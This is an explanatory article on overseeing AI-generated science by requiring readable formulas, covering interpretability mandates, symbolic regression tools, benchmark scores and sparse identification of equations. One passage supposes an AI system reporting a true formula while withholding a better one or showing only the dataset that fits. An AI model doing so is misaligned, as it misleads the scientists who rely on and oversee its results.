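# Requiring inspectable formulas as a way to oversee AI-generated science

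## What does it mean to require AI science in a form people can inspect?

AI systems now propose scientific results such as protein shapes, laws relating measured quantities, proofs and whole papers, and people have to decide whether to rely on them. One proposed safeguard is to accept a result only as an inspectable output, meaning a claim stated in a form that a person can read, compute with and test without access to the system that produced it. A short formula, a differential equation with few terms or a short program qualifies, but a neural network with a billion parameters does not, however well it predicts.

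The proposal matters more now because checking has become the bottleneck in research. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, Ma (2026) argues that AI has reduced the effort of writing papers more than the effort of checking them. Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and months of labour, which kept a good deal of unreliable work from reaching reviewers. In October 2025 the computer science section of arXiv, the preprint server, stopped accepting survey articles that had not already passed peer review. Ma also cites a finding that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference.

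*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) calls the distance between scientific output and people's ability to verify it the "verification gap", and forecasts that it could grow between 250-fold and 30,000-fold in five years. The claim that the gap will grow is harder to dispute than these figures, which deserve little weight. They assume that the length of tasks AI agents can manage will keep growing at its past rate while human checking stays constant, and task length is a poor proxy for the number of claims that need checking.

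A result from particle physics shows how well this safeguard can work. Gluons are particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists use scattering amplitudes to compute how likely a collision is to have a given outcome. Physicists had often presumed that one family of gluon amplitudes was zero. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) showed that these amplitudes are not zero for certain special momenta, and gave a formula for any number of gluons in one region of those momenta. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured the formula and another OpenAI model proved it. The physicists then checked it by hand against a standard recursion, which builds large amplitudes out of smaller ones, and confirmed that it obeys several identities that any such amplitude must satisfy. None of these checks required examining how either model works internally.

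### True, sound, honest

People overseeing an AI system may want to know whether its claim is true, whether it reached the claim soundly, and whether it is honest. A readable formula helps much more with some of these questions than with others.

An inspectable formula helps most with judging whether a claim is true. A reader can put in numbers, check the units, see whether the result stays sensible as a variable approaches zero or infinity, and then test the formula against new measurements.

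Soundness is harder to inspect, because a formula that survived a search through a million candidates looks exactly like one derived from first principles. Thais, Trotta and colleagues argue in *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment* (2026) that a correct prediction is not scientific knowledge if it comes from flawed reasoning or a spurious correlation. The gluon formula avoided this problem because it came with a proof, so it no longer mattered how GPT-5.2 Pro had guessed it. Empirical laws have no such proof. For empirical claims, *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) recommends using AI agents for experiments designed to refute a hypothesis, because agents can otherwise produce publishable findings faster than anyone can verify them.

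A formula reveals little about whether the system that produced it was honest. The system could report a true formula and withhold a better one, or report only the one dataset that the formula fits, and the formula would look no different than if the system had been honest. A long run of formulas that prove correct is some evidence of good faith, but only for cases where the system's outputs were going to be checked.

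### The weak rule and the strong rule

A usable requirement has to specify what the developer must provide, who reads it, and what happens if the developer has nothing readable to provide.

Along with the formula, the developer has to supply the meaning and unit of each variable, the value of each constant and the range over which the claim is supposed to hold. Chemical regulation offers a precedent. The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) cover models that predict a chemical's effects from its structure. They call for a defined quantity to predict, an unambiguous algorithm, a stated domain of applicability, measures of fit and predictive power and, if possible, a mechanistic interpretation.

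The reader is a person trained in the field and independent of the developer. (Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro would instead have a small program check a formal proof.)

Under the weak form of the rule, reviewers prefer a readable output but will accept an opaque model if nothing readable works. Under the strong form, they reject a claim that depends on an opaque model, however well it scores on tests.

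A model is opaque if people can test its predictions but cannot tell from its parameters how it works. The older term "black box" is broader, because *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) applies it both to models too complicated for a human to understand and to proprietary ones. A company can make a proprietary model public, but a large neural network is just as hard to understand after its weights are published, so the problem that matters for this rule is complexity.

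The best-known argument for restricting black boxes comes from outside natural science. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, considered two mandates for decisions such as bail. One would forbid a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The other, milder mandate would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. Both rules are weak, since either would still allow a black box that was more accurate than any interpretable model. Rudin's main example was COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts that uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS did.

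Rudin had yet to find a high-stakes application that needed a fully black-box model, but some scientific problems probably do need one, and the strong rule would mean giving up those results. It would exclude the predictions of AlphaFold, the neural network that predicts how proteins fold, which biologists use even though it has no known equivalent that fits on one page. Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues (2025) advocate formula-finding, but in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences* they recommend it where there is a reasonable expectation that a concise relationship exists. They concede that deep networks may be more appropriate for problems with a great many interrelated inputs, where accuracy is all that counts.

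The weak rule has its own loophole. A developer who searches half-heartedly for a formula will get a bad one, and can then cite it to justify using the network.

### When is a formula closed, and when is it short?

The kind of formula people have in mind is usually called a closed-form expression. It is built in finitely many steps from variables, constants and an agreed list of functions and operations, so whether a formula qualifies depends mostly on what the list includes.

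Take a pendulum, a weight on a light rod of length L, released from an angle θ where the acceleration of gravity is g. For small swings the period is 2π√(L/g), which for a one-metre pendulum comes to 2.01 seconds. The angle does not appear at all. That omission costs less than 1% when θ is 20 degrees, but at 90 degrees the true period is 2.37 seconds, 18% longer. The exact period is

4√(L/g) · K(sin(θ/2)), where K(k) = ∫ dφ / √(1 − k² sin²φ), with φ running from 0 to π/2.

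K is the complete elliptic integral of the first kind. As the swing shrinks to zero, K approaches π/2 and the exact law reduces to the familiar formula. But no finite combination of powers, roots, exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions equals K. Under a strong rule that allowed only those elementary functions, reviewers would accept the approximation and reject the exact law.

The exact law for the pendulum's period fits on one line if the list of allowed functions includes K, the complete elliptic integral of the first kind. Without K, a short program can express the same law, if programs are allowed. The program starts with the numbers 1 and cos(θ/2), replaces them with their ordinary average and their geometric mean, and repeats until the two agree. It then divides 2π√(L/g) by the result. When θ is 90 degrees, two rounds are enough for four decimal places. Whether the same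 physical claim is admissible therefore depends on a convention about notation.

The rule isn't quite empty, even though any function becomes closed-form once somebody names it. *Explainable AI* (Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo, 2026) gives Bessel functions, which solve equations found throughout physics and engineering, as an example of how naming a recurring structure made complicated behaviour easier to handle. The name is useful because mathematicians have worked out the functions' values, limits and series. A new name that an AI system gave to its own integral would bring none of that. So whoever writes the rule has to fix the list of accepted functions beforehand and be willing to add to it.

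A closed-form formula can still fill forty pages, which makes it useless to a reviewer. To prevent this, a parsimony constraint penalises or forbids complicated answers. Rudin's version, which is typical, is to choose the model that minimises the error rate plus λ times the model's size. If λ is 0.01, each extra piece of the model must cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth including.

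Size then needs a measure, and there are several. One can count terms (the pieces added together), operations, depth (how many operations sit inside one another) or bits (the length of the formula in a fixed code). The pendulum formulas come out like this, with K on the list, each numerical constant counted as one symbol, and four bits per symbol before any digits of the constants:

| Formula for the period | Terms | Operations | Depth | Bits |
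|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2π√(L/g) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 24 |
| 2π√(L/g) · (1 + θ²/16) | 2 | 7 | 4 | 52 |
| 4√(L/g) · K(sin(θ/2)) | 1 | 7 | 4 | 48 |

The middle row is the small-swing formula with its first correction, which is still about 2% too low at 90 degrees. The exact law has fewer terms and takes fewer bits than this approximation, and the two tie on operations and depth. Without K on the list, the exact law has no finite entry in any column.

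How simple a formula looks also depends on the choice of variables. The gluon amplitude for six particles has 32 terms when written in full. In the special region it reduces to a single signed product of four factors, and Guevara and colleagues think it entirely possible that a clever change of variables would give an even simpler formula. Bartlett and colleagues list the difficulty of defining "simplicity" objectively among the open problems of their field, and researchers also disagree about whether being short makes a formula understandable.

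### Who argues for it, and who requires it

Vinuesa and colleagues make the most direct case for parsimony. They argue that opaque models conflict with the scientific method, which needs mechanisms to justify conclusions, verify them and design the next experiment. A parsimonious model is as simple as the data allow. They expect such a model to be easier to read and to hold up better in new conditions, because it has less room to fit noise. They would accept some loss of accuracy for this, and cite Kepler's ellipses as simpler but less accurate than Ptolemy's system. That example is historically doubtful, because Kepler's planetary tables of 1627 were much better than the ones they replaced. Their other example, Galileo, suits the argument better. Constant gravity was the right place to start, even though it describes things falling through air less well than "heavy things fall faster" does.

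For engineering, they want regulators to move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding", because good test scores give little idea of where a model will stop working. Brunton co-invented sparse identification, so the enthusiasm for short equations is not surprising. But the three favor a much weaker requirement than the strong rule. They accept that a complicated explanation can be good if it breaks down into simpler steps, and that the level of explanation required should depend on the risk and the use.

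Thais and colleagues start from what science is for. They take its aim to be human understanding, and argue that an oracle whose predictions were always correct would not be doing science. They restrict this to fundamental research, a restriction that matters, since a doctor choosing a dose might be quite content with the oracle. They propose five norms for scientific AI:

- traceability: a chain of inference connects the claim to evidence and prior knowledge;
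- coherence: outputs agree with each other and with established findings, or flag the conflict;
- verifiability: people can check outputs against nature and earlier results;
- calibration: stated uncertainties are accurate;
- intelligibility: scientists can question the output, reason with it and see where it stops applying.

A bare formula meets some of the norms on that list better than others. It does well on verifiability and fairly well on intelligibility, and a reader can at least test its coherence. But it has no error bars unless somebody adds them, and it does not show the data and choices that led to it. Thais and colleagues do not ask for formulas. They expect each field to put the norms into practice differently. A chemist, for example, can have another laboratory repeat an experiment, while an astronomer has to look for independent lines of evidence that converge. Ma proposes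 a different format, a "blueprint", to address soundness, where a formula is weak. It lays out a paper's claims, evidence and assumptions as a graph, so that a reviewer can inspect the argument piece by piece.

No journal, funder or regulator appears to impose the strong rule. The closest wording is in the *Springer Nature journal policies* (August 2026), which class AI use that is opaque or generates unverifiable outputs as "not permitted". The examples given are fabricated data, undisclosed AI reasoning, AI authorship and peer review delegated to a language model. The policies do not require a formula, and they allow the use of AI to spot patterns in data, with oversight and disclosure. Nature's *Machine Learning Checklist* requires authors to state whether they have studied and validated the interpretability of their model, but they may answer "No".

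Drug regulators have adopted something very like the weak rule. In its 2024 reflection paper, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) prefers transparent models but says black boxes may be acceptable if developers show that transparent ones perform unsatisfactorily or lack robustness. Developers who use a black box then have extra work to do, including detailed documentation, a plan for monitoring the model and, for late-stage drug development, tests on newly collected data. The paper is guidance, not law, and EMA describes it as its "current thinking". The ten AI principles that EMA and the US Food and Drug Administration issued jointly in January 2026 are broader. In chemicals, the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* applies to models built with any technique.

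There are three main methods for applying the rule in either form. Symbolic regression searches for short mathematical expressions that fit the data well. Sparse identification, whose best-known version is SINDy, starts from a fixed list of candidate terms and picks the few that describe how a system changes. Program synthesis automatically writes a program that meets a specification, fits data or reproduces what a neural network does.

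## How does symbolic regression find a formula, and how often is it the right one?

Symbolic regression searches for a formula by trial and error. A program generates many candidate formulas, measures how well each one fits the data, and builds new candidates from the better ones. Ordinary regression is easier because a person has already chosen the form of the equation, such as a straight line, and the computer only adjusts the constants.

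Most symbolic regression programs use genetic programming, which imitates natural selection by repeatedly replacing some formulas with altered copies of successful ones. An earlier program, BACON, rediscovered simple physical laws from idealised data in the 1970s and 1980s by following search rules that its programmers had written. A common tool today is PySR, a free library first released in 2020. Its developer describes how it works in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023).

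### Trees, mutations and constants

PySR stores each formula as a tree. For example, the period of a pendulum with small swings is c·√L, where L is the length and c is a constant that combines the other factors. The multiplication sign is the root of the tree, with c on one branch and the square root on the other, and L is below the square root. This tree has four nodes, and by default PySR measures complexity by counting nodes. Users can change this measure and add their own functions, so a physicist could add K, the elliptic integral in the exact pendulum law.

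The search starts from random formulas of three nodes, such as c·L, and then repeats these steps:

1. PySR draws 12 formulas at random from a population of 1,000 and compares them. The best one usually wins, but one time in ten PySR passes over it and considers the next best.
2. PySR copies the winner and mutates the copy. A mutation can change a constant, swap one operator for another, or add or delete a branch. Inserting a square root above L turns c·L into c·√L.
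3. About one time in a hundred, PySR crosses two winners instead, by swapping a branch of one for a branch of the other. If c·√L receives the branch (a + b·θ²) in place of c, the result is √L·(a + b·θ²), which now depends on the angle θ.
4. The new formula replaces the oldest one in the population. Replacing the worst one would be more obvious, but it can make the whole population settle too early on variations of one mediocre idea.
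5. After many such rounds, PySR simplifies the algebra and uses a standard numerical optimiser to fit the constants in every formula.

Fitting the constants matters in science because the right formula with the wrong constants can match the data poorly. For small swings, c comes out near 2.006, which a physicist might recognise as 2π/√g. PySR simplifies expressions only occasionally, because reducing x·x − x·x to zero, for example, would lose an expression that is one mutation away from x·x − x·y.

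PySR also has to stop formulas from growing without limit. It penalises formulas whose sizes have become common in the population, rather than applying a fixed penalty per node, so the population keeps both short and long formulas. By default, forty populations evolve in parallel and occasionally exchange members.

### Choosing from the front

The search ends with a list of the most accurate formula found at each level of complexity. Removing every formula that a simpler one matches or beats on accuracy leaves a set called the Pareto front. A person or a rule then chooses one formula from this set.

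Suppose a class times pendulums of various lengths, released from angles of up to 90 degrees, and PySR returns the four candidate formulas below. The losses, which are invented, are mean squared errors in seconds squared.

| Candidate for the period | Nodes | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.2000 | none |
| a·√L | 4 | 0.0100 | 1.00 |
| √L·(a + b·θ²) | 10 | 0.0004 | 0.54 |
| √L·(a + b·θ²) + d·sin(L) | 15 | 0.0003 | 0.06 |

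*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) describes PySR's score as the accuracy gained divided by the complexity added, compared with the previous formula on the list. The software measures the gain as the fall in the natural logarithm of the loss. The second candidate has one-twentieth the loss of the first and three more nodes, so its score is ln(20)/3, or about 1.00.

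By default, PySR first discards every formula whose loss is more than 1.5 times the lowest on the front, then picks the one with the highest score from the rest. The lowest loss here is 0.0003, so the cutoff is 0.00045. Only the last two candidates are below it, and √L·(a + b·θ²) has the higher score. This is a sensible answer because it is the small-swing formula with its first correction. On score alone, PySR would choose a·√L, which leaves out the angle.

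This answer is also fragile. If the sine term had fit the timing errors slightly better and brought the last loss down to 0.00025, the cutoff would have fallen to 0.000375. PySR would then have rejected the good formula and returned the one with a meaningless sine in it. The exact law is not on the front in either case, because nobody put K on the list of functions. Lemos and colleagues claim only that PySR reduces infinitely many possibilities to a few candidates, not that it finds the one perfect equation.

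A fairer test of the search itself is whether the true formula appears anywhere on the front. Cranmer ran that test on nine laws that scientists originally found from data, including Kepler's third law, Hubble's law and the ideal gas law. Six programs each had five runs per law, with up to an hour on eight processor cores, and Cranmer checked the fronts by eye. PySR had the true law on its front in all five runs for seven of the nine laws. It never found Planck's law of radiation or the Rydberg formula for spectral lines.

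PySR succeeded in 35 of 45 runs. The runner-up, DSR, succeeded in 22, and two programs that rely purely on neural networks succeeded in none. Cranmer, who developed PySR and ran the contest, acknowledges that his role may explain some of its lead. In 17 of DSR's 23 misses, the program produced no usable formula, and an expert in DSR might have prevented some of these failures. The bigger limitation is that all nine laws are famous for being short, so the success rates are weak evidence of how the programs would perform on problems where nobody knows whether a short law exists.

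### What the search knew beforehand

Genetic programming copes badly with many variables, because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially. One way round this is to fit a formula to what a trained neural network computes, which is called distillation into symbols. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) describe a law that combines two unknown functions, each of which takes a search of a billion (10⁹) formulas to find. Searching for both at once means trying 10¹⁸ combinations. If a network first learns the two functions as separate parts, two searches of a billion each are enough.

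Their network treats a physical system as a graph. Each body is a node, one learned function computes a "message" for every pair of bodies, and a second function turns the sum of the messages into a prediction. In Newtonian mechanics the message should be a force, so the team tested this on simulated particles whose forces they knew. When each message had 100 numbers and no constraint on their use, the messages barely matched the forces, with a best R² of 0.036, where 1 is a perfect fit. Penalizing large messages raised R² to at least 0.977 for springs and gravity-like forces but left it below 0.01 for electric charges. Restricting each message to two or three numbers, one per dimension of space, worked for all of them. Whether the network produced a readable law depended on how people had constrained it.

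The team then tried a problem without a known answer. The task was to predict the density of a simulated dark matter halo, which is a clump of dark matter, from the haloes around it. The search produced a new formula that predicted better than the network itself on data unlike the training data. That is a good reason to use the formula, but it doesn't establish that the formula is the true one, and there was no known law to compare it with.

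Lemos and colleagues applied the same idea to real observations. They took NASA's record of the positions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals, and trained a network on 30 years of it. PySR then fitted a formula to 500 of the forces the network had learned to compute, and found Newton's law of gravitation. When the team estimated the masses again using the formula, they came out almost exactly right. The formula was also more accurate than the network it came from. But both searches had a good deal of help:

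| Study | Supplied by people | Left for the search |
|---|---|---|
| Cranmer and colleagues, dark matter haloes | Haloes already separated out, with positions, velocities and masses; influences that act between pairs and add up; a preference for compact messages; a list of operators | The formula, and how many numbers a message needs |
| Lemos and colleagues, solar system | Newton's second and third laws; forces that act between pairs and add up; the same physics in every place and direction; distance as a ready-made input | The force law, its constant, and every mass relative to the Sun's |

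Lemos and colleagues list their key assumptions in the abstract and argue that nobody can discover a theory without imposing some constraints. The result is impressive because the system wasn't given Jupiter's mass or the rate at which gravity weakens with distance. But people had already built the rest of the mechanics into the system, which found the one missing law.

Results can mislead when researchers overlook prior knowledge built into a program. *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (Schmidt and Lipson, 2009), published in *Science*, described a program that derived conservation laws and other equations of mechanics from recorded motion, supposedly with no prior knowledge of physics. Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, found that the program's scoring rule already incorporated physics.

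The rule compared pairs of rates of change in the data with the derivatives of each candidate formula. In Hamilton's version of mechanics, a system has an energy function H. Its position q changes at the rate ∂H/∂p and its momentum p changes at the rate −∂H/∂q. Dividing one by the other gives

(dp/dt) / (dq/dt) = −(∂H/∂q) / (∂H/∂p).

The left side comes from measurements and the right side from the candidate formula. A program that rewards formulas for making the two sides agree is looking for Hamiltonians, even if it was given no explicit information about mechanics. Hillar and Sommer added that for systems in general the score is flat, so it can't guide a search. *Science* rejected their comment. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data*, a 2023 review, still repeats the original claim that the 2009 algorithm needed no prior knowledge of physics, kinematics or geometry.

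A reviewer cannot tell from the finished formula what scoring rule the program used. Someone who believes that the program was given no physics will take the formula's agreement with Hamilton's equations as independent confirmation of them, when the program had selected for that agreement. A developer who submits a formula should therefore also submit the scoring rule, the list of operators and any laws built into the search.

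### Language models as proposers

Since 2024, researchers have also used language models to propose formulas. Unlike PySR, these models have been trained on physics texts. An early system, LLM-SR, gives the model a description of the problem and its variables, and the model writes an equation as a short Python function with blanks for the constants. A numerical optimiser fills in the blanks, and LLM-SR tests each function on the data and puts the best ones back into the prompt for the next attempt. This division of work makes sense because language models are good at suggesting plausible forms, while optimisers are much better at finding precise values for the constants.

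In LLM-SR, the model only makes suggestions inside a fixed loop. *SR-Scientist* (Xia, Sun and Liu, 2025) lets the model run the investigation. Its agent can write code to explore the data, submit an equation for testing, look at where the errors are, and revise. It gets up to 25 turns per round, and its best equations are carried over to the next round. Without the data-analysis tool, the share of problems on which the agent's equation was accurate to 1% fell from 64% to 36% with one of the models.

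*A-SR* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits the work among four roles, all played by the same language model. A generator proposes new equations, an analyst looks for missing terms, a simplifier shortens them, and a reviewer checks that the code runs and the constants are well behaved. A controlling program decides which role acts next and which past successes or failures to show it.

Unlike PySR, all these systems can recall a known formula instead of finding it from the data. If a problem mentions two masses, a distance and a force, for example, a language model can simply write down Newton's law of gravitation. In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) saw signs of this on a standard test set of 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. The error fell sharply within the first few attempts, whereas a real search would have improved gradually.

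### The scores

LLM-SRBench was designed to prevent this kind of recall. Of its 239 problems, 111 are Feynman equations solved for a different variable, so the task might be to find the distance between two masses given the force. The other 128 combine textbook terms with invented ones. A reaction rate, for example, might include the familiar kA² and the invented kA²/(1 + βA⁴). GPT-4o proposed the terms and checked that they were new, and two experts judged whether the results were plausible.

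The benchmark reports two kinds of success, and confusing them is an easy way to misread results in this field. Numerical accuracy is the share of problems on which all of a formula's predictions fall within some tolerance, often after the worst 5% of predictions are discarded. Symbolic accuracy is the share on which the formula is equivalent to the true one. Shojaee and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge equivalence with the constants removed, and its judgments matched those of human judges on 94.6% of a sample of 130.

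In April 2025, the best symbolic accuracy was 31.5%, from LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini, but only on the benchmark's 111 rearranged equations. On the 128 problems with invented terms, no system averaged more than about 14%. The paper reports a best score of 28.1% for these problems, but that covers only the ones from materials science. Across the whole benchmark, LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini solved roughly 22% of the problems.

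Some of the 31.5% may also be recall. GPT-4o-mini solved 7% of the rearranged equations without seeing any data. Xia and colleagues left these problems out of their own tests, because nearly half of them reached a very small error after the first round. On the problems with invented terms, which they count as 129, numerical and symbolic accuracy come far apart:

| System | Problems | Numerical accuracy | Symbolic accuracy |
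|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini | 111 rearranged equations | 39.6% (within 10%) | 31.5% |
| LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini | 25 materials problems with invented terms | 88.3% (within 10%) | 20.2% |
| PySR | 129 with invented terms | 29.5% (within 1%) | 4.7% |
| SR-Scientist with GPT-OSS-120B | 129 with invented terms | 63.6% (within 1%) | 7.0% |
| SR-Scientist with GLM-4.5-Air | 129 with invented terms | 48.3% (within 1%) | 7.8% |

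The first two rows come from Shojaee and colleagues and the rest from Xia and colleagues, so comparisons between the two groups are shaky. The comparison with PySR is also a bit unfair, because Xia and colleagues limited it to 100,000 candidates per problem, while its default settings allow 300,000 mutations per population in a single round. But these differences don't easily explain the gap within each row between how often a method found an accurate formula and how often it found the true one. SR-Scientist with GPT-OSS-120B produced formulas accurate to 1% on nearly two thirds of the problems, but found the true formula on only one in fourteen.

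The 2026 results have mostly raised numerical scores. A-SR reached 48.30% with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, compared with 25.79% for the best earlier method using the same model. Because that score measures numerical accuracy at 1% tolerance, it isn't comparable with the 31.5% and doesn't show that AI now finds the right law half the time. It also averages performance on training and validation data.

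*L2G-SR* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) got much further with the same small model by training a separate network to estimate, from the data alone, how far a candidate's structure is from the unknown true formula. It used both this estimate and the ordinary error to guide the search. Numerical accuracy reached 89% on the physics problems and 100% in materials science.

They measure correctness by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one formula's tree into the other's, divided by the size of the true tree. On the physics problems it averaged 0.239, or roughly one edit for every four nodes of the true formula. The measure is lenient because it ignores constants and numerical exponents, so x² and x³ count as the same. Without the structural guidance, the distance was 0.361 and numerical accuracy was 74%, so the guidance helps with both.

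All of these scores come from models well behind the current frontier, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 can do. Huang and colleagues chose lightweight models because they had limited computing resources, and they leave the latest models to future work. GPT-5.2 Pro's correct gluon formula is encouraging, but calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many attempts failed.

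### Good predictions from the wrong formula

A formula can be accurate to 1% and still be wrong. Huang and colleagues give the example of x − x³/6, which is almost the same as sin x near zero. At x = 1 the two differ by just under 1%, so on data between −1 and 1 the cubic would pass the benchmark's numerical test. At x = 3, however, the sine is 0.14 and the cubic is −1.5. A formula can also have the right form but be inaccurate. For example, exp(1.05x) has the same form as exp(x) but is 65% too high by x = 10.

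Real searches make this kind of substitution. In *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression*, Saveliev, Holt and colleagues (2026) ran their system 25 times on simulated lung tumours whose equations they knew. The true equations for growth include the terms x and x·log x, where x is the tumour's volume. Twelve runs found both terms, and the other thirteen approximated them with √x and log x. Those thirteen had a larger error, about 0.023 against less than 0.001, but PySR averaged 0.40 on the same problem. A team that didn't know the true equations could easily have been satisfied with an error of 0.023.

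All 25 runs missed another term, which adds cell killing proportional to the square of the radiation dose. Its coefficient is a tenth of the coefficient on the dose itself, and the simulated doses never went above 2 gray, so leaving it out added little error. At 10 gray the two terms would be equal, and a formula without the squared term would miss half of the cell killing.

Testing formulas outside the range of their data catches many wrong ones. In one test problem from Zhao and colleagues, on the growth of *E. coli* bacteria, PySR's formula had a normalised error of 0.04 inside the range of the data and 1.01 outside it. Always guessing the average would give an error of 1. The error of LLM-SR's formula rose only from 0.021 to 0.026. Shojaee and colleagues also found that methods with higher symbolic accuracy predict better outside the original range. But such a test needs new data from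 conditions where the rival formulas disagree, which may be expensive or, with patients, unethical to collect.

But a formula can be useful without being exactly right. Saveliev and colleagues also applied their system to a dataset with 263 variables about RNA polymerase II, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA and often pauses on the way. They treat the resulting equation as an approximation, but they could still read a hypothesis from it. The terms for DNA methylation, a chemical marking on the DNA, had a negative effect overall, which suggested that methylation suppresses pausing. When the team treated human cancer cells with a drug that removes methylation, the pauses became more frequent and stronger.

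More computing power won't fully solve the problem. Finite, noisy data usually fit several formulas about equally well, and researchers try to choose among them by scoring each formula's probability or description length. The search may also never reach the best formula, because there are so many candidates. Lemos and colleagues point out that an alphabet of M symbols gives M^L strings of length L. With 15 symbols, there are about 6 × 10¹¹ strings of length 10 and 3 × 10²³ of length 20, and fitting constants adds further work.

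In 2022, Marco Virgolin and Solon Pissis proved that symbolic regression is NP-hard, so no method can be fast on every case unless a whole class of famously hard problems also has fast solutions, which most computer scientists doubt. The huge number of possible formulas doesn't by itself make the problem hard, since clever methods can sometimes skip nearly all the possibilities.

In a simplified case, there is one observation, with six inputs equal to 3, 34, 4, 12, 5 and 2 and an output of 9, and the formula may only add inputs together, using each at most once. Finding a formula that fits is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard. Each further input doubles the number of combinations, so 50 inputs give about 10¹⁵. More than one formula can also fit, since 4 + 5 and 3 + 4 + 2 both equal 9.

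NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many real laws are short enough to find, as PySR showed by finding seven out of nine. But because the problem is NP-hard, a failed search is weak evidence that no good formula exists. This makes the loophole in the weak rule hard to close, because a reviewer has no quick general way to tell whether the developer gave up early. The reviewer can at least ask for the operator list, the settings and the computing time, and run a second search on the same data.

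## How does sparse identification find equations of motion, and what must people supply first?

Symbolic regression must search an enormous space because it can build any formula its operators allow. Sparse identification avoids most of that search by using regression to choose only from terms that a person has listed in advance, called the candidate library. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015) introduced SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) in *Discovering governing equations from data*.

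SINDy produces differential equations, which relate how fast each quantity in a system changes to the current values of all the quantities. A computer can start from known values and use the equations to predict the system's behavior in small time steps.

### Fit, delete, refit

Suppose an enzyme is breaking down a chemical in a stirred flask, and someone wants a law for the chemical's concentration, s. In this invented example, SINDy would work as follows:

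1. Measure the state, meaning the quantities that describe the system, at many moments. Here the state is just s.
2. Estimate the time derivative ds/dt at each moment, for instance from the differences between neighbouring measurements.
3. Choose a library, such as 1, s and s², and work out the value of every term at every moment. When s is 2, the values are 1, 2 and 4.
4. Find the coefficients that make the sum of the terms match the derivatives as closely as possible.
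5. Set every coefficient smaller than a chosen threshold to zero.
6. Refit the terms that are left, and repeat until no more drop out.

With several variables, the fourth step solves the matrix equation

Ẋ = Θ(X) Ξ,

where Ẋ holds the derivatives, Θ(X) holds the values of the library terms, and each column of Ξ holds the unknown coefficients of one equation.

If the measurements are noiseless and spread evenly over concentrations from 0 to 2, the first fit gives ds/dt = −0.05 − 0.61s + 0.16s². With a threshold of 0.1, SINDy deletes the constant and refits, which gives ds/dt = −0.71s + 0.20s². Both coefficients now exceed the threshold in magnitude, so the procedure stops.

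The standard demonstration is the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in a heated fluid that Edward Lorenz published in 1963. With the usual constants, its equations are

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

A library of polynomials up to degree two has ten terms here: a constant, the three variables, their three squares and their three products. Three equations with ten terms each make thirty coefficients, and only seven of them are not zero:

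| Library term | dx/dt | dy/dt | dz/dt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x | −10 | 28 | 0 |
| y | 10 | −1 | 0 |
| z | 0 | 0 | −8/3 |
| x² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| z² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xy | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| xz | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| yz | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Brunton and colleagues tested SINDy on a harder version of this problem, with polynomials up to degree five. That gives 56 candidate terms per equation, and trying every combination would take about 7 × 10¹⁶ fits. SINDy needs only a handful, because the unknown coefficients just multiply known numbers, so each fit is an ordinary linear regression. It kept exactly the right seven terms and got their coefficients to within 0.03%.

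The method also found the right terms when the team added a good deal of noise, but they added it only to the derivatives and left the states exact, which is an easier test than real experimental data. When the noise became too large, SINDy started selecting the wrong terms before the coefficients had become very inaccurate, so small errors in the coefficients are not a reliable early warning that the terms will be wrong.

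### When the right term is missing

The enzyme equation above is wrong. The data came from the law ds/dt = −s/(1 + s), in which the reaction rate levels off at high concentrations because all the enzyme molecules are occupied. The library contained no ratio, so SINDy could not find this law. It instead returned a two-term equation that accounts for 98.6% of the variation in the rate. But above a concentration of about 3.6, this equation predicts that the enzyme will produce the chemical it is supposed to break down.

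SINDy's output doesn't show whether the library was missing a term. In *Data-driven discovery of governing differential equations across physical systems*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) list ratios among the forms that a fixed library can fail to capture. A variant called SINDy-PI can handle ratios by multiplying out the fraction, but someone must first suspect that the equation contains one.

Some failures are easier to notice. *Data-driven discovery of dynamical models in biology* (2025) tests SINDy on the Oregonator, a model of a chemical reaction whose three main concentrations rise and fall in cycles. With clean data and every term up to degree two, SINDy recovered the model exactly. With only first-degree terms, it produced equations that failed, and simulating them is enough to reveal the failure.

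Listing every possible term also causes problems, because the values of many terms rise and fall together and the regression can't separate their effects. *Ill-Conditioning in Dictionary-Based Dynamic-Equation Learning* (2026) compares true and recovered equations for systems including a standard predator-prey model. When SINDy left out a true term, it included wrong ones that were strongly correlated with the missing term. Brunton and colleagues found a similar problem with a simple linear system, which SINDy identified correctly from polynomials up to degree two or three but not when they added degrees four and five.

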